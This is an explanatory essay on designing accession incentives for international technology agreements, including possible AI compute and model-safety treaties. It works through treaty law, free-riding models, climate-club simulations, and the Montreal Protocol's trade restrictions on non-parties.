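# Designing incentives for countries to join technology agreements early

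## What accession incentives are

Accession incentives are the benefits, penalties and entry terms that make a government more willing to become bound by an international agreement, or willing to do so sooner. In strict legal usage, "accession" means joining a treaty that other states have already concluded. More broadly, it means any act by which a state becomes bound by a treaty. The broader sense suits the study of incentives because founding members need persuading as much as latecomers do.

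The main difficulty in designing accession incentives is that states have reason to wait. The first states to join an agreement on a technology restrict their own firms and laboratories, pay for the inspectors, and run the risk that nobody follows, while their rivals outside carry on as before. A state that joins ten years later finds the inspectors trained, the rules tested and most of its trading partners already inside. But if every government waits, the agreement never starts. A designer can reward the states that join first, but these rewards are often rights or exemptions that newcomers do not get, which can discourage newcomers from joining.

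The problem is acute for two possible agreements on artificial intelligence. A compute agreement would regulate who may obtain or use large amounts of AI computing power, and on what conditions. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, similar to the one in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A model-safety agreement would regulate how developers test, secure and release advanced AI models.

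### Signature, ratification, accession and entry into force

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, an agreement creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. No majority of countries can vote a reluctant one in, so the designers of an agreement can only change how much a country gains or loses by joining or staying out.

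A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. It first signs the text, which does not normally bind it to the treaty's terms. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does, however, oblige a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The state then accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. Under some treaties, signature alone is binding, a practice that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, associates mostly with routine matters between two parties. A state that never signed can accede instead. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *glossary of select depositary terms*, it is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree.

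A treaty binds the states that have consented to it only once it enters into force. If the text does not specify a date, the default is that the treaty enters into force when every state that negotiated it has consented, which would give each of them a veto. Drafters of multilateral treaties therefore commonly set a participation threshold, which requires a certain number of states to consent and sometimes requires particular kinds of state to be among them. A state becomes a party when the treaty enters into force for it. All other states are non-parties, including those that have signed but not consented to be bound.

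Years can pass between these steps. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member of the Council. The convention was therefore not yet in force two years after it opened for signature.

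The convention is nonetheless the only treaty among the international AI instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys. The rest are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. They include the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These principles have 47 adherents. They are several years older than the convention, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the expectation that governments more readily endorse agreements with lighter obligations.

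### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Governments delay ratification for many reasons, including domestic politics. Economists focus on one that would remain even if every parliament were efficient and supportive, which is that much of what an agreement produces is a public good. One user of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and nobody can exclude others at a reasonable cost. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives satellite positioning signals and the eradication of smallpox as examples. A lower risk of catastrophe from a dangerous technology is also a public good, since an agreement that prevents an engineered pandemic protects non-parties too.

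Free riding means enjoying what an agreement achieves without bearing its costs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how much it would reduce cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A government concerned only with its own country's welfare counts only the damage its emissions do at home. In a world of ten equal countries, each would count a tenth of the damage it causes and make a tenth of the cuts that would be best for all ten together. With the actual sizes of national economies, the figure rises to about 12 percent. This calculation assumes that countries differ only in size, but a more detailed model with twelve regions gave a similar result, with governments setting carbon prices at 11 percent of the efficient level.

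A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. Nordhaus names four conditions for a successful club: there is something worth sharing; every member gains even after counting its dues; members can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves; and no member wants to leave. NATO is one example, in which members contribute defence spending and cooperation and receive security.

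Most agreements on a technology could yield both public and excludable benefits. Reduced danger benefits everyone, while members can keep access to equipment, each other's markets or confidential test results among themselves. Designers need to judge whether the excludable benefits are valuable enough to persuade countries to help provide the public ones. If they aren't, designers can borrow an incentive from another area, usually trade. Nordhaus calls a sanction of this sort an external penalty because it changes the payoffs through a relationship unrelated to the original problem. For example, states that protect whales might put a duty on the goods of a state that hunts them.

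### The choice between joining and staying out

A government acting in its own interest joins an agreement when the benefits of membership, minus the burdens, exceed what it would get by staying out. It would usually get something by staying out, because outsiders still receive the public good that the agreement provides.

Suppose, for illustration, that an existing agreement gives every country a benefit of 10, whether or not it has joined. If one more country joined, everyone's benefit would rise to 11, but the new member would bear a cost of 4. It would get 7 by joining and gets 10 by staying out, so it stays out, even though its joining would benefit the world by far more than 4. If members then created an extra benefit worth 2 for members only and imposed a penalty worth 2 on outsiders, joining would be worth 9 and staying out 8, so the country would join, which neither measure would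 have achieved alone.

The same measures have much less effect at the start. Three small founding states have little to share with a fourth, and a trade penalty from three small markets does little harm. Potential founders can also choose between joining now and joining later, and a government convinced that membership will eventually benefit it may still prefer to wait.

Staying out of an agreement has one disadvantage that nobody has to design. Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation* that a free rider cannot influence the members, who set their policies without regard to the harm it suffers. This could matter a good deal for a technology whose rules are still unwritten, since the states negotiating them write definitions and technical thresholds that fit their own industries.

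The comparison looks different to a country that leads in the technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models entry into an AI treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing. The leading state may prefer to race if it is likely to win, values victory highly and thinks a catastrophe improbable. But even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may do better inside the treaty, given values for victory and catastrophe that the paper treats as plausible. A state that is behind can also offer concessions to bring the leader in. Much depends on the values assigned to victory and catastrophe, which are guesses, and governments may well guess differently.

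Joining an agreement is also different from complying with it. A state decides on membership once, Harstad observes, but on compliance every day, and it can profit from cheating until the others notice, so compliance can be harder to secure than membership. The economist Scott Barrett disagreed in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, arguing that cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of enforcing compliance. Barrett's view is most convincing where violations are easy to see, because a government that dislikes the rules can openly stay out or withdraw and has little reason to cheat. Where a government could hide a violation, for instance inside a data centre, the incentive to join may attract states that do not intend to keep the rules.

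### Four levers

A designer can alter the government's comparison in four ways.

| Lever | Effect on the choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits reserved for members | Raises the value of being inside | NATO members protect one another |
| Penalties on outsiders | Lowers the value of staying outside | Parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened to restrict trade with non-parties |
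| Special terms for the first members | Raises the value of joining now | The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave five states permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council |
| The price asked of latecomers | Raises the cost of joining later | Applicants to the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate concessions with existing members before they enter |

A withheld benefit can be hard to distinguish from a penalty. If nuclear suppliers refuse to sell to states that will not accept inspections, a former customer experiences a penalty, while a state that never bought anything only misses a benefit. Members have to give something up each time a state accepts a reward. A penalty requires no sacrifice from them as long as the threat alone is enough, but most sanctions, once imposed, also hurt the countries that impose them. Nordhaus recommends a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders partly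 because it would benefit the members that levy it. In his model, small tariffs hold together a large coalition that makes deep emissions cuts, whereas without any sanction the only stable coalitions do very little.

Governments can combine rewards and penalties. When India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, its potential export market was shrinking and it had been promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Using rewards and penalties in sequence also has some theoretical support. In the model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy is to use only rewards while few cooperate, then switch to punishment once cooperation reaches a set level. This suits a small club, which has few members to reward and little power to punish. According to the paper, though, the sequence is probably unrealistic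 for climate agreements because states find punishment so hard to carry out. A designer who plans to rely on penalties later should therefore know in advance who will impose them.

Special terms for founders and penalties for latecomers both influence when countries join an agreement by making it less attractive to wait. But a penalty works only while governments can still avoid it. Once the founding period ends, it gives those that haven't joined another reason to stay out.

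A penalty for joining late need not involve money or tariffs. States that helped draft the AI convention may sign it without an invitation. A state that neither took part nor belongs to the Council of Europe, such as China or India, must wait until the convention is in force and then obtain an invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent. Invitations lapse after five years, and non-member states that join must help pay for monitoring (Council of Europe, 2025). The founders therefore have a say over who joins later, and each new applicant needs the consent of more governments than the one before.

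### Fair rewards and lock-in

Lock-in is an advantage that an early member keeps after the reason for granting it has gone. A fair reward for joining early compensates a member for taking on a cost or risk that later members avoid, and it should be roughly proportional to that cost or risk.

There is a good case for such rewards, because without them early effort can put a state at a disadvantage. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Harstad explains it with renewable energy. A country that has already invested in renewables can limit its emissions cheaply, so it gets a smaller emission allowance in the negotiations. Countries that invested less find the agreement costly and hold out for better terms. Governments that foresee this invest less before the talks begin. A credible promise that early movers will not end up worse off for their effort partly solves the problem.

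A privilege can start as a fair reward and turn into lock-in. For example, the founders of a compute agreement might open their data centres to inspectors five years before anyone else and receive extra votes in the inspection body in return. Once every member accepts the same inspections, the extra votes no longer compensate for anything. Real cases are less clear, because holders of a privilege usually argue that the reason for it still exists, and sometimes they are right. Defenders of the Security Council veto argue that it keeps the great powers inside the United Nations, while critics say it preserves the 1945 distribution of power.

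Treaty law tends to favour the holders in such a dispute. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The AI convention is stricter, because no amendment takes effect until all parties have accepted it. Each permanent member of the Security Council can block a Charter amendment that would remove its own veto. Treaties also usually lack a test for when they have served their purpose. Finke examined a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement; their exit provisions deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave. A newcomer that objects to a founder's privilege must therefore persuade the founder to give it up, join on unequal terms, or stay out.

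## Counting who must join before others follow

The number of states that must join before others follow depends mainly on what membership offers. In economic models, few states, often no more than three, stay in an agreement that produces only a public good. If members also share benefits that outsiders lack, or jointly penalise outsiders, each new member can give the next state a stronger reason to join.

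### Why agreements on a pure public good stay small

No international authority can force a state to remain in a treaty. Economists therefore look for self-enforcing agreements, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1994) studied such agreements with two models, one in which countries choose once and one in which they make the same choice repeatedly. In both, when many countries share a resource, an agreement achieves little more than they would achieve without one.

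The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of the single-choice model in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each country receives a benefit of wQ, where Q is the total pollution that all ten prevent, and bears a cost of cq²/2, where q is the amount it prevents itself and w and c are constants. A country acting alone counts only its own benefit and prevents w/c units, or 40 in this example. Members of an agreement also count one another's benefits, so with three members each prevents three times as much.

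| Members | Each member prevents | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A country deciding whether to become the third member gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and the model assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. Full membership wouldn't last either, because a country that left the other nine would get 32,600 instead of 20,000. The agreement therefore settles at three members. It raises the world's total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 percent of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

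A country that leaves does lose something in this model, because the remaining members stop counting its benefit and so do less themselves. When one of four members leaves, it prevents 120 units fewer, and the other three together also prevent 120 fewer. The leaver loses 2,400 in benefits but saves 3,000 in costs. In larger agreements, the temptation to leave is stronger, because the loss from leaving grows in proportion to the number of other members, while the saving grows roughly with the square of the membership. The constants w and c affect the loss and the saving equally and cancel out, so a more serious danger would make cooperation more valuable without bringing in a fourth member. Harstad finds the same limit of three in a similar model and points out the same cancellation.

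The number three depends on the assumed shape of costs and benefits. With other shapes, the FAO example gives stable agreements of anywhere from no countries to all of them, but when many join, they gain very little from cooperating. Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, also found that the number varies with the problem. Three countries can be too many, but for some problems 200 is not.

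Actual treaties often have far more than three members, partly because many require little of them. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveyed statistical research on why states ratify environmental agreements and found that tighter obligations reduce participation, as the models predict. But monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter states from joining.

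Harstad gives another reason, based on the length of the agreement. If one state drops out, the remaining members may sign only a short agreement, hoping it will come back. Under a short agreement, the hold-up problem discourages everyone from investing in clean technology. This hurts the state that dropped out too, so it may decide that leaving isn't worth it. The threat of a short agreement is believable only if the missing state matters enough for the others to wait for it. Where it does, founders could agree on a short first term that becomes a long one once that state has joined.

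### How club goods make joining spread

Members of a public-good agreement cannot easily punish free riders, because reducing their own contributions harms everyone. If the agreement provides a club good, members can withhold it from free riders alone. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* tests how much this matters by comparing participating states' emissions with a weighted average of non-participants' emissions. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement had no statistically detectable effect on participants' greenhouse gas emissions. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to a group of refrigerant gases called HFCs, attracted similar participation to the Paris Agreement and sharply reduced participants' HFC emissions. The paper attributes the difference to the Montreal Protocol's club design, but replacing one group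 of chemicals is also much easier than replacing fossil fuels, so lower costs may explain part of it.

In an invented example of how a club good can make membership spread, ten identical states consider an agreement that costs each member 4. Each member's effort gives every state, inside or outside, a benefit of 1. Each existing member also adds 0.5 to the advantage of membership, by sharing something with other members or by penalising outsiders. A state that joins k existing members therefore has a net gain of 1 − 4 + 0.5k.

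| Members already in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state's net gain | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reward needed | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the club good, joining would always leave a state 3 worse off than staying out, so nobody would join, even though ten members would each be 6 better off than with no agreement. With the club good, the tipping point is six members. The seventh state breaks even by joining, and if it joins, the eighth, ninth and tenth each gain by following. Bringing in the first six one by one takes rewards of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, a total of 10.5.

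The rewards should continue for a while after the sixth state joins. With six members, each has only five partners and would gain 0.5 by leaving if its reward stopped. With seven, each breaks even. With ten, each gains 1.5 by staying, so the rewards can end.

The arithmetic assumes that states know all these numbers, that outsiders do not retaliate, and that somebody can pay the 10.5. It also treats the states as identical. In practice, a designer would first approach the states that need a small reward or that add a lot to the gap, such as those with large markets. The FAO example suggests that differences between countries could help an agreement form, because countries with more to gain have a reason to go first.

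Some evidence suggests that payments work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2021) used behavioural experiments and game theory to study a climate agreement, and found that financial incentives for poor countries led to larger emissions cuts and higher overall welfare. These results concern the size of the cuts, though, and payments might affect a country's decision to join differently. Bellelli and colleagues offer more direct evidence from actual treaties, reporting that states are more likely to ratify those that offer developing countries financial or technical assistance.

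Payments can also cause trouble if members can keep renegotiating them. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 from cooperation and divide it by majority vote. If they start with 100 each, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and a majority can overturn any division in the same way. A designer could reduce this problem by publishing a fixed schedule of rewards before recruitment begins.

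A treaty can also keep members by holding their money. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) describes a treaty in which countries pay an initial fee into a fund, which later returns money to them according to how much they have cut emissions. The refunds give them a reason to stay and to comply. But the fee also raises the cost of joining, which is already too high for the first six states in the example.

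The example's strongest assumption is that states do not look ahead. Each compares its position just before and just after joining and ignores what others will do next. If the first state were sure that nine more would follow, it would foresee a gain of 1.5 and might join without any reward. If it expected nobody to follow, it would want compensation for as long as it remained alone. Either expectation could come true because states acted on it.

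Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, analysed this problem for a clean technology that becomes cheaper to run as more countries adopt it. In one version, a leading group can adopt the technology at once and the rest only later. The leaders benefit only if the others follow, which the others have no reason to do unless the leaders have adopted. When countries choose their own timing, the number of existing adopters sometimes determines whether adoption spreads to everyone or dies out, much as in the ten-state example. But when countries are patient, switching is cheap and the savings from wide adoption are large, the same starting point can lead to either result, depending on what countries expect.

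Narita and Wagner suggest that long-term targets, such as limiting global warming to 2 degrees, can help countries expect the better result. A target costs much less than a series of rewards, but it works only if governments believe it. They have good reason to doubt it, since elections and economic conditions may change another country's plans long before the target date.

### Simulations of a climate club

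The ten-state example uses invented numbers, but Nordhaus used data on trade, emissions and national income to estimate how real economies would respond to a club with trade penalties. His 2015 model divides the world into 15 regions. Club members must maintain a minimum carbon price, meaning a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide, and all charge the same percentage tariff on every import from non-members. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, and in each case searched for a membership that no group of regions would want to change.

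| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9 percent | All or nearly all join at low rates |
| $25 | 18 percent | Full participation from about 2 percent |
| $50 | 36 percent | Over 90 percent of the possible gains from about 5 percent |
| $100 | 72 percent | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. The Kyoto Protocol also had no penalty for staying out, and when Nordhaus started the model with the original group of countries that had binding targets under it, cooperation collapsed every time.

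The $100 club does badly because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without making the tariff more costly for non-members. Most regions prefer to pay the tariff, and the penalty weakens further because few members are left to levy it. At moderate tariff rates, requiring a $100 carbon price produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than requiring $50. A designer therefore has to choose the obligations and the penalty together. If founders cannot agree on a strong penalty, an agreement with modest obligations may achieve more than an ambitious one.

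Nordhaus estimates the United States' incentive to join a club with a carbon price of $25 once all other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, but with a 4 percent tariff it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of this $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs and $36.7 billion from the tariffs that the United States can itself levy on countries still outside. The gain from levying tariffs shrinks as more countries join, and disappears when everyone has.

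This makes it easier to start Nordhaus's club than the agreement in the ten-state example. The United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 percent tariff on all other countries even if it were the only member. But the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and a single country that taxed all its trading partners could hardly count on that. The simulations are better evidence that a large club can hold together than that a small one can get started. Nordhaus has no firm view on how a club would begin, and mentions both a large founding conference and a small group that invites others.

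Regions also differ in how easily a club can attract them. Across all versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent, the European Union in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Regions that trade a lot and emit little per dollar of output joined most often. South Africa emits a lot for the size of its economy, so it loses whether it joins and makes expensive cuts or stays out and pays the tariffs.

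*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) dealt with several of these weaknesses. Its model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, calculates the trade penalties that would work best for members, and lets outsiders retaliate with their own trade taxes. A core group moves first, and the others then decide whether to join. With the European Union and the United States as the core, the highest carbon price that every country would still accept was $53 a ton, which cut world emissions by 18.6 percent. Adding China to the core raised the price to $89 and the cut to 28 percent, or 68 percent of the cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. With the European Union alone as the core, the cut was 33 percent of the ideal.

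Every country joined in all three cases, so members never had to use the penalties. The size of the founding markets determined how much the club could ask of other countries. When a club relies on trade, the number of members is therefore a poor guide to the tipping point, since one more founder with a large market can matter more than many small ones. The model does not explain why the founding group would form, and getting China into one with the United States and the European Union may be harder than any later step.

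Founders could also ask less of others than of themselves. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a club in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. If the first tier raises its price, the second has to raise its own, which rewards first-tier countries for extra effort. In Iverson's model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and worldwide emissions cuts are four and a half times what countries would make without coordination.

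Membership can also shrink after it has spread. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models a climate coalition that regions can enter or leave at any time as the world warms. Rising temperatures widen the gap between what members and outsiders emit, which makes staying outside more attractive, and the coalition shrinks. The threat of an abrupt change in the climate gives every region a reason for caution, but it also strengthens free riding, which has the larger effect in the simulations. Advanced economies remain in the coalition, while emerging and developing ones repeatedly enter and leave.

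Cai and colleagues also compared sanctions with benefits for members, such as shared technology and lower tariffs. These benefits grow with the coalition's share of the world economy. Sanctions and benefits sustained coalitions of similar size, but benefits left the regions better off overall, while sanctions cut emissions more. Their more worrying result for a designer is that a growing danger can weaken an agreement, so incentives that were large enough when the last state joined may later need to be increased.

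### Participation thresholds as insurance

Rewards compensate states for joining while membership is small, but a participation threshold can make them unnecessary by delaying the obligations. Suppose the agreement in the ten-state example takes effect only after seven states have ratified it. If fewer than six others have ratified, a state that ratifies is not yet bound and loses nothing. If exactly six have, its ratification brings the agreement into force and gives it the benefits of seven members' efforts. If seven or more have, it gains at least 0.5 by joining. Ratifying therefore never leaves a state worse off, and the designer saves the 10.5 in rewards.

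The threshold protects early joiners, who take on the agreement's burdens only if enough others do too. If it is too low, it gives them little protection. In the example, an agreement that took effect with four members would leave each of them wanting to get out, and a fifth state would lose 1 by joining. If the threshold is ten, every state knows that the agreement will take effect only if all the others join, but any one of them can block it or demand concessions for its consent. The best threshold in the example is just above the tipping point. In practice, designers don't know exactly where that point is, so they have to decide whether setting the threshold too low or too high would be the worse mistake.

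A threshold also protects states only at the beginning. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number required for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A threshold also does not help a government that passes laws or builds facilities before the treaty takes effect, so states that need to prepare early may still want a reward.

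The Montreal Protocol of 1987 could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Without the consumption requirement, eleven minor consumers could have brought it into force with little effect on the ozone layer. The requirement ensured that major users were bound from the start, but the protocol could still take effect if some stayed out. It did so in January 1989, and its restrictions on trade with non-parties gave the remaining states a further reason to join.

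The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 removed tariffs on products such as computers and semiconductors. It was to take effect only if participants covering about 90 percent of world trade in those products had accepted it by April 1997. The participants extended their tariff cuts to all WTO members, including those that made no cuts, so they set the threshold high to keep the free riders' share of the trade small. The founding group fell short of 90 percent, but enough others joined in the following months. A threshold this high gives the largest traders something close to a veto, although the agreement does not name them.

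The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names the states that must join. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations. The list gives these states the fullest protection, since none has to give up testing under the treaty while a listed rival remains free to test, but it has also kept the treaty from taking effect. Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 brought the number of missing ratifications to nine. The other holdouts included the United States and China, which had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed.

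Requiring specific states to ratify before a treaty takes effect makes most sense when the agreement would be worthless, or dangerous to its members, without them. Even then, a long list is risky because it could let a country the others could do without block the treaty. A designer could name only the two or three indispensable states and require the other ratifying states to account for a set share of the relevant activity. The treaty could also let the states that have ratified bring it into force among themselves after a set number of years.

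Where even a modest worldwide threshold is out of reach, smaller agreements may be a better start. In the simulations in *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*, attempts at a global agreement alone never reached the quorum needed to make it binding. Some groups of states cut emissions for a time, but their efforts faded. When those groups could make binding local agreements, cooperation took hold in one group after another until it covered all of them. The best results came from switching to a global agreement once cooperation reached a certain level, which was 40 percent in the main simulations. Actual treaties offer some support for starting small, since Bellelli and colleagues report that states are considerably more likely to ratify regional environmental agreements than global ones.

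Their survey also includes a study by Leinaweaver of 55 environmental agreements, which found that those with participation thresholds and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications, perhaps because states took the commitments more seriously. This fits the theory that thresholds reassure early joiners. But drafters may be more willing to set a threshold when they already expect many states to ratify, so we can't tell from these figures how many ratifications the thresholds themselves produced.

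## Restricting trade with non-parties

A participation threshold protects the first members, but it gives other states no reason to join once the agreement is in force. Non-party measures, rules requiring members to treat outsiders worse, can give them one. The best-known example is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which cut non-parties off in stages from trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention later did much the same with some ingredients of chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined both treaties, although researchers disagree about how much the trade restrictions contributed.

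### How Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol worked

The protocol originally controlled five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and solvents, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs by 1998. Without rules on trade, a manufacturer could have moved its CFC plant to a non-party and kept its old customers. The ozone layer would have gained nothing, and the new host would have risked losing jobs and exports if it joined. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* quotes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who described the trade rules as a way to attract members and to keep CFC plants from moving to countries that stayed out.

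The first restrictions were on imports. Under the original wording in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, parties had one year from the protocol's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, so the ban applied from January 1990. Because of the protocol's participation threshold, the parties already accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so a CFC plant in a non-party could sell only to the remaining third or less. That market shrank whenever another state joined.

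Export rules put pressure on countries that bought CFCs rather than made them. From January 1993, developing countries that were parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Industrial countries still could, but those exports now counted against their own consumption limits. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that produced 100 tons and exported 20 to a non-party therefore consumed 80 tons under the old rule and 100 under the new one. If its limit was 80, it had to cut another 20 tons. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the purpose was to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 banned all exports to non-parties by countries that accepted the amendments.

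A developing country without its own CFC industry risked losing its supply in 1993 if it stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, but if it joined, it could keep buying from other parties during a ten-year grace period.

Bans on the chemicals alone would still have let factories in non-parties export refrigerators containing CFCs. The parties therefore drew up a list of products, which took effect in May 1992. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and pre-polymers for making foam. Parties that had not objected to the list had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. This extended the penalty to much larger industries. In 1987, American companies sold just over $500 million worth of CFCs a year, while the goods and services that involved them were worth $28 billion, according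 to the OECD.

The parties did not draw up similar lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before any product ban could have started.

Products made with CFCs but not containing them were harder to deal with. Electronics firms used CFCs as solvents, and food companies used them for flash-freezing. Article 4 gave the parties five years to decide whether restricting such imports was feasible. In 1993 their panel of technical experts advised against it, because some products contained traces that laboratories could find only at great expense, and electronics cleaned with CFCs contained no detectable trace. The parties accepted the advice, so the restriction never took effect. But until that decision, electronics exporters outside the protocol could not be sure of keeping their largest markets, and the uncertainty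 may have influenced some governments.

Article 4 also dealt directly with the relocation of factories. Parties had to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the controlled chemicals. They also had to stop offering new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of equipment that would help a non-party produce them. The requirement to "discourage" exports was weak, and a determined company could still have built a plant abroad, but it would have had to do so without export credits and sell the output mainly to other non-parties. The restrictions did not apply to equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals or to technology for developing alternatives, so a non-party could still buy what it needed to stop using CFCs.

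A non-party could escape the Montreal Protocol's import restrictions if it reported its data and a meeting of the parties found it in full compliance. The current text extends this exemption to exports. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the protocol's Implementation Committee considered data from 22 non-parties and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient. The exemption may have removed one reason to ratify, though a state that already complied had little to lose by joining. It also tied the penalty to a country's use of the chemicals rather than its legal status.

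### Non-parties to later amendments

Since 1990 the parties have added many chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, and each amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The current UNEP text of *Article 4* therefore defines non-parties separately for each chemical. A state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it joined the protocol in 1989, so early members could not refuse new obligations and keep all their trading rights.

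Trade restrictions did not make countries ratify the Montreal Protocol's amendments quickly. Trade bans on the chemicals in the London Amendment began in August 1993. By September 1997, according to the OECD, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. The bans gave little incentive to ratify to countries that traded little in the added chemicals. Broader trade ties may also matter. The abstract of *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* reports that countries with more exposure to regional trade agreements ratified the amendments faster, especially if those agreements had provisions on ozone-depleting chemicals.

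The Kigali Amendment applies the same approach to HFCs, which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. It requires parties to ban trade in HFCs with states that have not accepted its HFC controls. The amendment took effect in 2019, but its trade bans do not start until 2033. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* credits the protocol's club design with lowering participants' HFC emissions relative to those of non-participants. Because the bans were not yet in force, they cannot have caused that difference directly, although governments and companies may have acted in anticipation of them.

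### Did the trade measures bring states in?

Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew quickly at first, from about 30 parties when it entered into force in January 1989 to 163 by September 1997, an average of about 15 new parties a year. Some of this growth came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which created new states that then joined. Growth later slowed to fewer than three parties a year. In September 2009, East Timor's ratification brought the total to 196 and made the protocol the first environmental treaty with universal membership, as de Anzizu (2023) notes in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now lists 198 parties.

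Victor thinks the threat of trade restrictions is partly why so many countries joined. The timing fits, since the import ban, the product list and the export ban all took effect between 1990 and 1993. But several other incentives appeared in the same years, and statistical studies have reached different conclusions.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, modeled ratification of the Montreal Protocol as a yes-or-no decision that can depend on what other countries choose. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out. They also found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most governments acted without regard to what others did. The result on trading partners is some evidence that the trade measures did not drive ratification, because a ban should hurt a country more as more of its partners join. The study may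 have rejected free riding because the trade measures had made it unprofitable, or because CFC controls were cheap enough that few governments were tempted.

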